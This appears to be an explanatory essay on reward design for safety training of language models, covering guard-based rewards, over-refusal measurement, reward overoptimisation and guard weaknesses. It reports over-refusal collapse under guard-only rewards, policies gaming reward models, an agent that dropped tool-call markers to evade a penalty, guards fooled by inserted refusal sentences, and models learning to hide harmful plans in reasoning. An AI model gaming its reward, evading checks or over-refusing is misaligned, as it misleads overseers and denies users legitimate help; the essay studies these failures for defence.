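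The policy refused almost everything in the safety test when trained with the guard-only reward. The hybrid reward made the policy much safer while reducing refusals below their original level.

The measured improvement in safety depends on the judge. In non-thinking mode, WildGuard classified 1.9% of the hybrid policy's responses as unsafe, while Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% as unsafe. The two judges' results are close for the guard-only policy because refusals are easy to recognise as safe. Answers that don't refuse a harmful request are harder to judge. The higher figure deserves more weight because WildGuard is the same kind of classifier as the one that supplied the reward. Qwen3-235B isn't fully independent either, since another version of it helped label Qwen3Guard's training data.

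The team concludes that the hybrid policy kept its general abilities, but in thinking mode its score fell from 55.9% to 51.2% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and from 65.6% to 63.5% on competition mathematics.

### Why a safety label alone rewards refusal

Under the guard-only reward, a refusal and a useful safe answer both earn 1 when the guard labels them correctly, so the policy gets no extra reward for being useful. Differences in the guard's error rates then determine which response earns more on average. Suppose the guard labels 99% of refusals safe but only 90% of safe partial answers, because some contain alarming words or count as controversial. Refusing then earns 0.99 on average, and answering carefully earns 0.90.

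GRPO can turn this small gap into a strong incentive to refuse. In a group of seven refusals and one partial answer that the guard wrongly rejects, the average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the partial answer has an advantage of −2.65 and each refusal has one of 0.38. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant would not change these advantages, because the standard deviation changes by the same factor. Developers therefore cannot solve the problem by scaling down a guard-only reward, and have to add a second signal that distinguishes useful answers from refusals.

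Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University saw the same collapse in early experiments for *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, when they trained only on harmful prompts with a safety reward. The reward quickly levelled off near its maximum, responses became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too. A blank or irrelevant response would also have earned a high safety reward.

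### Measuring over-refusal

The refusal rate reported by the Qwen team is a poor measure of over-refusal because the test set mixed 2,000 harmful prompts with 210 benign ones, and the report gives no separate rate for the benign prompts. If the rate covers the whole set, the guard-only policy in non-thinking mode refused all but about 75 prompts. Even if all 75 were benign, it must have refused at least 135 of the 210 benign prompts, or 64%. The hybrid policy's 5.3% rate amounts to about 117 refusals, which could include none of the benign prompts or more than half of them.

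The guard-only policy's win rate on Arena-Hard fell by only one or two percentage points, which would be unlikely if it also refused ordinary requests. It probably refused mostly prompts that resembled the attacks in training.

Dedicated over-refusal tests contain only requests that a model should answer. The most common is the safe part of XSTest, which has 250 prompts. OR-Bench is larger. Language models wrote harmful prompts for it, rewrote them as harmless ones that still look toxic, and filtered the results. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses the safe XSTest prompts and the 1,319 prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset.

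With 250 prompts, a measured refusal rate of 10% has a 95% margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points, so small differences on XSTest may be due to chance. The results also depend on the model that decides what counts as a refusal. When the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard marked a response as a refusal, it was correct 91% of the time on XSTest and 83% of the time on WildGuard's test set. The same label triggers the −5 cap in the hybrid reward, so some answers are probably scored as refusals by mistake.

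Developers can also train a model on its test data, by accident or on purpose. The Carnegie Mellon researchers found XSTest in the training data of two publicly released models they wanted to compare with their own, both trained with a defence called circuit breaking. They retrained both models without XSTest before testing them on it.

### Different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

The hybrid reward penalises refusals even when refusing is right. *AMARIS* (2026) presents a system that revises a grader's rules during training and keeps a record of earlier revisions. In one logged case, a general penalty on refusals made them rarer but later led to overly direct answers to risky questions about drug doses. The system then proposed a narrower rule that penalised refusals only for clearly benign requests, and only when the response offered neither next steps nor a reason for urgency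 or caution. This is only one example, but it shows why developers may want the penalty to depend on the prompt.

*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses Qwen3Guard as a reward model. A safe response earns a reward of up to 1.5 on a harmful prompt and up to 0.5 on a prompt classified as sensitive. On sensitive prompts, the policy can also earn a reward for complying.

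Lee and colleagues use Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that the answer to a fixed yes-or-no question is yes. In one version of their reward,

reward on harmful prompts = 1 − probability of harm

reward on other prompts = helpfulness ÷ 4 − probability of refusal

with helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. On a harmless prompt, an answer with a helpfulness of 3.5 and a refusal probability of 0.02 earns 0.86. A refusal with a helpfulness of 1 and a refusal probability of 0.95 earns −0.70. Harmful prompts made up 40% of the training set, and borderline and general prompts 30% each. Before training, attacks from the HarmBench collection succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 28.7% of the time. At the end of training the rate was at most 3.3%. HarmBench's own classifier judged the responses, so this measurement did not rely on Jev.

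TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), the method in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, also divides the prompts, and its experiments test more of the design choices. The researchers first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate about 3,600 DeepSeek-R1 responses to harmful prompts, stopping early to keep its reasoning varied. They then applied GRPO with 2,000 prompts.

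On harmful prompts, OpenAI's moderation service scores the final answer from 0 to 1 in each of several categories, such as violence and harassment. The safety reward is

1, if the highest category score is below 0.1

1 − highest category score, in all other cases

A refusal with a harm score of 0.02 and a careful answer with a score of 0.09 both earn a reward of 1, so the threshold removes the incentive to refuse just to lower a small score. On harmless prompts, a general preference model scores the answer, and the function σ converts that score to a number between 0 and 1. In both cases, the reward drops to zero if the response does not separate its reasoning from its answer in the required format.

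The harmless prompts included ordinary instructions and borderline requests from the easier part of OR-Bench. The researchers varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%. They measured how often the trained models resisted four kinds of attack on HarmBench prompts and how often the models answered the safe XSTest prompts. A larger share of harmful prompts made the models safer but also increased refusals and shortened the reasoning. Adding the borderline prompts reduced refusals without making the models less safe.

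TARS balanced safety and compliance better than the same reinforcement learning without a chain of thought, and better than two methods that trained on reasoning examples without reinforcement learning. In the PAIR attack, another language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until it succeeds. When the TARS-trained model finished its reasoning in the proper format, it resisted this attack 94% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained by imitation.

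The researchers also tested whether the split rewards were necessary by replacing the moderation score with the preference model on harmful prompts. The two designs produced similar trade-offs between safety and compliance. With split rewards, developers could get a wider range of policies by changing the prompt mixture, including safer ones that refused more. Earlier in the paper, the researchers credit the split with a better trade-off, but this experiment mainly supports the claim about range. A single preference reward could also avoid collapse, because the preference model gives unhelpful refusals low scores.

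### Opposing rewards for the reasoning and the answer

TARS scores only the answer for harm, whereas the Qwen team's rewards also penalise harmful reasoning. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) instead reward somewhat harmful reasoning. They argue that a model can judge an ambiguous request better if it works through the harmful interpretation before answering.

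Kim and Kumar first tested four openly available reasoning models on 1,000 harmful prompts. The reasoning seldom became harmful, but when it did, the answer tended to as well. They infer that these models either avoid the dangerous interpretation and refuse, or follow it and fail to return to a safe answer. The test used only clearly harmful prompts, so it supports their explanation of over-refusal on ambiguous prompts only indirectly.

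Their method, SEAR (Safety Exploration through Adversarial Reasoning), uses the same kind of moderation score for both parts of a response to a harmful prompt:

reasoning reward = harm score of the reasoning, up to a maximum of 0.3

answer reward = 1 − harm score of the answer

On harmless prompts, the whole response receives a helpfulness reward, the average of a reward model's score and a language-model judge's score.

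Simply adding the two rewards soon made answers to harmful prompts safe, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and helpfulness declined. When Kim and Kumar then skipped responses whose answers already had the maximum safety reward, the reasoning became less harmful over training.

Adding the two rewards fails because the total doesn't show which part of the response earned it. Suppose one response has a reasoning reward of 0.3 and an answer reward of 0.5, while another has 0 and 0.8. Both totals are 0.8, so GRPO treats the responses as equally good. SEAR instead applies the reasoning reward only to the reasoning tokens and the answer reward only to the answer tokens, and calculates a separate advantage for each. Training then favours the first response's reasoning and the second response's answer. With this change, the reasoning became moderately more harmful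 and the answers stayed safe.

Kim and Kumar compared the methods on resistance to two kinds of attack and compliance on three over-refusal tests, including XSTest. They combined the two rates into a quadratic mean (the square root of the average of their squares).

| Model | Parameters | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| SEAR | 1.5 billion | 0.930 |
| Added rewards, same data | 1.5 billion | 0.910 |
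| TARS | 7 billion | 0.909 |
| Answer reward only (Kim and Kumar's reproduction of TARS) | 1.5 billion | 0.892 |

The reproduction is the fairest comparison because it used the same data, starting model and scoring models as SEAR. Kim and Kumar averaged the parameters of four training runs for each of the three methods they trained themselves, because the opposing rewards made individual runs unstable.

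The combined score does not penalise imbalance between the two rates. A model that resisted every attack but refused every harmless request would still score 0.71. A model with rates of 100% and 80% would score 0.906, slightly more than a model with 90% on both. The F1 score that Mu and colleagues used for their rule-based rewards would rank the balanced model higher.

Kim and Kumar also replaced the start of each model's reasoning with harmful text and let the model continue. On one set of harmful prompts, SEAR's answers had an average safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.869 for the model trained only on the answer reward and 0.610 for Qwen3-1.7B. On a second set, the scores were 0.815, 0.769 and 0.677. The moderation service that supplied the training reward also produced these scores, so scores from another source would be a stronger test.

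SEAR also creates a risk that its combined score doesn't measure. In the example Kim and Kumar print, the model works through the steps of blackmailing someone and then refuses. Anyone who runs an openly released model can read that reasoning. The cap of 0.3 limits how much harmful reasoning the reward encourages, but the reasoning could still help an attacker. A company could hide the reasoning from users, but the method's safety would then depend on keeping it hidden.

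### DeepSeek-R1's safety reward

DeepSeek trained R1 with a safety model that scores the entire response, including the reasoning, and a helpfulness model that scores only the final summary. A harmful plan in the chain of thought can therefore lower the reward even when the summary is harmless. Scoring helpfulness only on the summary limits how much that reward affects the model's reasoning.

Both models scored only general queries. DeepSeek used fixed rules to check answers in mathematics and code, because it had found that policies exploit learned reward models in long training runs.

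This concern also limited how long DeepSeek used the safety reward. The final reinforcement-learning stage had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the helpfulness and safety reward models only in the last 400. With longer training, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy's performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek documents this failure only for the helpfulness model, but it applied the short schedule to both.

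*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that R1 still gave ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's comparable o3-mini, and R1's were often more detailed. The two models differed in all their training, so the comparison doesn't show whether the reward caused the gap. DeepSeek's own service adds a separate system that reviews responses against written safety standards, but people who run the released model themselves have to supply their own.

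### Beam's context-aware judge

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a more detailed account of a safety reward in a released model. Beam, from the company Reflection, is an openly released model with 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active for any one token. Reflection trained one copy for coding and reasoning and another for safety and general alignment. It then used distillation to train a final model with both copies as teachers.

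The safety teacher's reward comes from a judge that labels each response as an answer, a refusal or a pivot to something safe.

| Request | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Answer | Refusal or pivot |
| Harmful | Refusal or pivot | Answer |

Unlike OpenAI's safe-completion reward, this table does not score how useful a response is. For a harmful request, a bare refusal and a thoughtful redirection both pass, but a safe partial answer passes only if the judge labels it a pivot. On a harmless request, that label makes the answer fail.

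Reflection gives the judge extra context that depends on the task. For a conversation with several turns, the judge receives the earlier turns. For a jailbreak, it receives the undisguised request, so it can recognise harm even if the prompt is encoded or surrounded by innocent questions. For an agent using software tools, it receives a description of the unsafe action. With only the last prompt and response, the judge could miss harm in all three cases. A mislabelled task would still reward the wrong behaviour, as would a wrong tag in Llama 2.

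The tasks cover harmless, borderline and harmful requests, with one harmless task for every five harmful ones. Reflection removed tasks that the model already handled reliably before reinforcement learning. Safety tasks made up 5% of the teacher's reinforcement-learning mixture.

Despite the penalty for refusing harmless requests, this stage made the teacher more cautious. The share of harmful requests that it refused or redirected rose by 8.3% in relative terms, and the share of harmless requests that it answered fell by 10.5%. Distillation partly reversed both changes, lowering the first share by 4.4% and raising the second by 9.9%. The final model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. If each change is relative to the stage before, approximate rates for each stage can be calculated from these figures.

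| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 86% | 83% |
| After reinforcement learning | 93% | 74% |
| After distillation | 89% | 82% |

The one-to-five mixture probably contributed to the drop in the middle row. Its harmful share was 83%, and TARS also refused more as that share grew. The recovery during distillation may have come from the second teacher, which Reflection had trained for coding and reasoning. All these figures come from Reflection's own test, which is scored similarly to the training judge, so they may overstate performance under a different definition of refusal.

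Reflection compared earlier safety teachers with 100 billion and 501 billion parameters, trained on the same data with the same recipe. The larger teacher's over-refusal rate was 48.7% lower in relative terms, but its pass rate on harmful requests was also 3.1% lower, so some of the extra compliance may have been misplaced. The test was a preliminary version of the one used for the final model. Bai and colleagues had found that larger preference models combined helpfulness and harmlessness more easily, and Mu and colleagues had found that larger graders led to fewer needless refusals. Reflection instead varied the size of the model being trained.

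## What happens to harm classifiers under optimisation

Every reward described so far depends on the harm scorer staying accurate as the policy changes. Developers usually measure accuracy on a fixed test set of responses from people or earlier models. Training moves the policy away from such responses and towards harmful ones that the scorer fails to flag.

### How a few missed answers multiply

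Invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose that half of a starting model's answers to a prompt are safe, with a helpfulness of 0.5, and half are harmful, with a helpfulness of 1.0. A yes-or-no classifier catches 95% of the harmful answers. The rest, 2.5% of all answers, get no penalty. With a penalty weight of 2, the formula for the policy that training favours gives these shares for two values of the KL strength β:

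| Answer | Reward | Starting share | Share at β = 0.2 | Share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 50% | 62% | 12% |
| Harmful, caught | −1.0 | 47.5% | 0.03% | almost 0 |
| Harmful, missed | 1.0 | 2.5% | 38% | 88% |

At β = 0.2, the classifier's recall has dropped from 95% to below 0.1%, although the classifier itself has not changed. A developer who monitored training with the same classifier would see the share of answers flagged as harmful fall from 47.5% to 0.03%.

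Real training stops short of this optimum, and the responses a real scorer misses may share no feature that a policy could learn. The risk is greatest when they do share one, such as a phrase or a format, because the policy can then add it to almost any answer. Real scorers may also start with more misses than this one. For example, Llama 2's safety threshold missed 45% of unsafe responses on a fixed test.

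### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the general effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of human judges, who would have been too expensive to use at every stage of training. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored its responses with both that model and the gold model.

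The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. The constant a sets the early gain, and b sets how quickly the smaller model's errors eat into it. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the curve runs as follows.

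| KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 25 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| 54.6 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 81 | 9.0 | −0.89 |

Beyond a divergence of 54.6, the policy is worse than before training. Larger reward models had a smaller b, while a hardly changed. In this example, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. Picking the best of many finished responses, without any training, produced a similar rise and fall.

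In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting model but did not improve the gold score at a given distance from it. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. Where it holds, the penalty limits the damage from a flawed scorer without improving the scorer.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons hold up about equally well under optimisation. A developer can therefore use a fixed test to choose between two scorers, but not to predict how much a model can be trained against the better one before its scores become unreliable.

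Random error alone would not explain the fall. If a scorer adds independent, normally distributed noise to a normally distributed true score, the expected true gain is

gain in the scorer's output × variance of true score ÷ (variance of true score + variance of noise)

If the true score and the error have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real, and the true score keeps rising however far training goes. It can fall only if there are errors of another kind, such as systematic ones that the policy can learn to exploit.

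More training data delays the decline, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller reward models with up to 4 billion parameters, and as many as 300,000 comparisons. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of K and ln M)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. Once K is well above ln M, more optimisation brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. If K is not the limiting factor, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the attainable gain by only about 12%. Aouad and colleagues optimised by selecting or reweighting responses instead of running PPO or GRPO, and like Gao and colleagues they studied general preferences, not harm.

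### Evidence from safety rewards

Nobody seems to have measured this curve for a guard model using human judgements of harm throughout training. Recent work on safety rewards gives less direct evidence.

*f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) reports experiments with a small reward model trained on comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Policies trained only on their own scored responses did poorly on safety, especially with GRPO, and fell into degenerate refusals. The paper calls this consistent with exploitation of the reward model. Including existing preference data in every update reduced the problem. But a policy can collapse into refusal without exploiting the reward model, as the Qwen team's guard-only policy did.

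*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a similar gap between reward and performance in a guard model trained by reinforcement learning. The guard had to label an input harmful or harmless and explain why. A reward based on matching keywords gave high scores to outputs whose label was "harmful" but whose explanation argued that the input was harmless. The developers switched to a language-model judge, but when the harmless training examples resembled those from the earlier fine-tuning stage, the guard still earned a nearly perfect reward in training while becoming less accurate on harmless inputs in testing.

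The Qwen team's two safety judges gave unsafe rates of 1.9% and 13.5% for the same policy. This gap also fits over-optimisation, but it may only reflect different standards of harm.

### How much guard models disagree

Those standards vary widely. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares guards on several sets of labelled responses. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 45.2 on the SafeRLHF test, while the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 70.5 in strict mode, which counts "controversial" text as unsafe. The table gives F1 scores for the four-billion-parameter version, which the team used as a reward, and for four other guards.

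| Guard | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest | Output of reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 84.5 | 45.2 | 67.9 | 89.8 | 72.0 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 86.3 | 64.2 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 71.4 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 60.4 | 44.2 | 62.4 | 86.3 | 61.1 |
| NemoGuard (8B) | 81.4 | 57.6 | 78.5 | 86.2 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B, strict) | 86.7 | 69.8 | 86.6 | 92.7 | 84.0 |

A developer who looked only at HarmBench would find Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard nearly equal. On SafeRLHF they are almost 25 points apart.

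The Qwen team points out that guards and datasets follow different safety policies, so the same response can be unsafe under one and acceptable under another. A low score may therefore reflect a difference in policy rather than a poor guard. The four-billion-parameter version of the team's own guard, Qwen3Guard, scored 69.5 in strict mode on ToxicChat, a test of user prompts, and 82.8 in loose mode, which counts controversial text as safe. On Aegis, another prompt test, it scored higher in strict mode, with 90.8 against 76.3 in loose mode. The report's averages for Qwen3Guard use whichever mode did better on each test, which gives it an advantage in comparisons with guards that have only one mode.

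Such disagreement affects what a policy learns to avoid when the classifier is used as a reward, as well as which answers get through when it is used as a filter. A policy trained against Llama Guard 3 could keep producing many of the responses that SafeRLHF's annotators labelled unsafe, without having to search for unusual wording.

### Refusal wording as a sign of safety

Several guards also share an error, treating the language of refusal as evidence that a response is harmless. Safe RLHF's cost model had the opposite problem and reacted to alarming words in harmless answers.

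Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, traced this to training data. WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Half are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In the data for GuardReasoner, another family of guards, 99.4% of refusals have that label. Developers often get their harmless examples from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and their harmful ones from models without safety training. Few responses in the data contain both a refusal and harmful instructions.

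The researchers inserted a short refusal sentence into responses already labelled harmful, leaving the harmful content unchanged. They tried three such sentences, and three unrelated sentences as a control, on nine guards from six families. They measured the share of harmful responses for which at least one of the three sentences changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. The results below are for six of the guards on 282 responses from WildGuard's test set, with the sentence inserted at the start.

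| Guard | Harmful responses caught before insertion | Verdict changed by a refusal sentence | Verdict changed by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner (1B) | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 62.4% | 6.4% | – |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 81.2% | 6.0% | – |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (8B) | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

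More than half of WildGuard's correct verdicts became wrong, and the control shows that extra text alone did not cause this. The effect was larger when the inserted sentence was a more complete refusal. It also occurred when the sentence was inserted in the middle or at the end of responses, and smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family. On a second test set, inserting a refusal at the end changed 59% of WildGuard's verdicts.

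The Nemotron guard performed barely worse with refusal sentences than with control sentences. Its training data included 5,200 extra safe responses, many of which explained a danger or offered an alternative instead of just refusing. This supports the training-data explanation, although the guards differ in other ways.

Feng and colleagues found a weakness that a policy could exploit, but they did not train a policy against any of these guards to see whether it would. Beaver-v1's reply about murder weapons had the same form, in that it declined, gave advice and then declined again. That is one response from a model trained against a different scorer, but it shows that policies can produce such text without an attacker's help.

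The refusal penalty in the Qwen team's hybrid reward might not prevent this. When a refusal sentence changed Qwen3Guard-8B's verdict to harmless, it also changed the guard's separate label from compliance to refusal in only 19% of cases. Most of the other responses would presumably have kept their full helpfulness score. A single refusal sentence changed this guard's verdict to harmless in only about 3% of trials, but optimisation can make such errors common.

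Feng and colleagues also tested a repair that found the internal components producing the shortcut in each guard and switched them off, without retraining the rest. Across seven guards, the average share of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and accuracy on unmodified responses stayed about the same. They fitted the repair to refusals at the start of a response, but it also worked on refusals elsewhere in the response. The repair removes one known shortcut, and a policy trained against the repaired guard might still find another.

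### An agent that dropped the marker

Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, saw a policy get around a penalty in training. They trained agents in a simulated environment where calls to software tools normally appear between formal markers. On malicious requests, the reward penalised any response that contained a marker, but the agents could still try to call tools by leaving the markers out.

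Checking for the marker detects tool calls almost perfectly on ordinary output, but it failed because training changed the output. Sha and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to recognise refusals, and gave the reward only if the response contained no marker and clearly refused. They compare agents before and after the whole training procedure, so their results don't show how much the classifier contributed. A policy could in principle satisfy both conditions by refusing in words and attempting an unmarked call in the same response.

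### Retraining the scorer on new outputs

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that optimising against a simplified stand-in for human intentions inevitably leads to exploitation. A more practical aim, suggested by Gao's curve, is to push the peak far enough out that training can stop before it.

The most direct way to correct the scorer is to collect responses from the current policy, label them and retrain the scorer on data that include the text it has been scoring wrongly. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this with general preferences in AlpacaFarm, a simulated benchmark. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round, but the gains shrank. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover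 from early over-optimisation, even with a better reward model.

Aouad and colleagues found slow improvement with more data, but all their comparisons came from a fixed starting model. Retraining adds examples from the policy after it has changed, so their finding doesn't count against this remedy.

Safe RLHF retrained its scorers on new labels in each of its three rounds and added new attack prompts from the second round on. It did not run the later rounds with the first cost model for comparison, so the benefit of retraining a harm scorer is plausible but unmeasured. The drawback is clearer, because annotation took far longer than training.

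### Combining several scorers

An ensemble scores each response with several models and combines their scores, for example by using the most pessimistic one. Researchers have tested ensembles on general preference rewards. Aouad and colleagues cite work showing that ensembles can reduce over-optimisation, and *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study reporting in its title that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

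The earlier example shows how both halves of that title can be true. Suppose the example had a second classifier that also catches 95% of harmful answers, and the reward penalised any answer that either classifier flags. If their errors are independent, the harmful answers that both miss make up only 0.125% of all answers. After training at β = 0.2, those answers make up 3% of the policy's output, compared with 38% under one classifier. At β = 0.1, they make up 27%. If the two classifiers miss the same answers, the second adds no benefit. Guards trained on data with the same link between refusals and safe labels could easily miss the same harmful answers.

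The stricter rule also causes more false alarms. If each classifier wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, independently of the other, the pair wrongly flags almost 10%. This increases the policy's incentive to refuse.

*REFLECTOR* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule. It trains a model to interrupt a harmful answer, comment on what went wrong and refuse. The method targets jailbreaks that hide a request inside a puzzle, so that the harm emerges only partway through the answer. The safety reward is 1 if HarmBench's classifier and GPT-OSS-120B, an openly released OpenAI model acting as a judge, both classify the response as harmless, and 0 otherwise. Elsewhere the paper names only GPT-OSS-120B as the reward model, so it is not entirely clear whether both scorers were used in training.

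On one puzzle attack, a model based on Llama 3.1 went from 10.0% harmless responses to 92.3%. Most of the gain came from the first stage, in which the model imitated examples and reached 88.2%. Reinforcement learning helped more on some other tests, such as toxic prompts from WildChat, where it raised the share of harmless responses from 72.4% to 81.2%.

Ma and colleagues did not compare the two-scorer rule with either scorer alone, so the case for requiring both scorers to agree rests on argument rather than experiment. When they replaced GPT-OSS-120B with Qwen's guard, the result on the puzzle attack fell to 89.4%. This shows that the choice of scorer matters somewhat, but it does not test whether two scorers work better than one.

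Ma and colleagues' main evaluation also used the measure that defined the reward. As a check, they had other models judge the saved responses. On indirect jailbreaks, GPT-OSS-120B rated 94.6% of responses harmless, and three other judges rated 97% to 99% harmless. Ma and colleagues conclude that their figures are conservative. But a more lenient judge may miss more harm, and the most lenient was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model from which the policy had been trained. The XSTest tests used 200 prompts for which a refusal counted as success, so they can't show whether the stricter reward increased over-refusal.

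### Keeping a scorer out of training

A scorer that isn't used in training can reveal exploitation, though it can't prevent it. Gao and colleagues used their gold model this way. If the training score keeps improving while the separate score stalls or worsens, the developer knows to stop training.

This practice has a better record in safety work than ensembles. The Qwen team's hybrid policy would have looked almost completely safe if the team had not used a second outside judge.

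The separate scorer should have different weaknesses from the training scorer. WildGuard, for example, is a poor check on a policy that may have learned to add refusals to harmful answers. A separate scorer also loses some independence if developers repeatedly use its score to choose between training runs, because they are then optimising against it. Human judgements avoid the errors that models share, but cost more. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) includes a human check of the grades that GPT-4o assigned during training. This kind of check is most useful on responses from late in training, when the policy has had the most opportunity to find the grader's errors.

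*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes training the detector too. One policy searches for flaws in a fixed reward model, while an auditor learns to use the reward model's internal activity to recognise responses that exploit those flaws. The method reduced flattery, excessive length and cheating on coding tasks, and an auditor trained on one of these problems helped with others. The experiments did not include a harm scorer.

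### Whether to score the reasoning

Developers of reasoning models also have to decide whether the scorer receives the chain of thought. The Qwen team's reward covers both the chain of thought and the answer. For OpenAI's safe-completions, Yuan and colleagues scored only the final response, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders are not given the reasoning. The main argument for leaving the reasoning out is that penalising it can teach the model to hide harmful plans instead of abandoning them.

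The argument for including the reasoning in what the classifier scores is strongest for openly released models such as Qwen's, because any user can read their reasoning. The Qwen and OpenAI experiments used different models, data and reward formulas, so their results can't show whether including or excluding the reasoning produces the safer policy.
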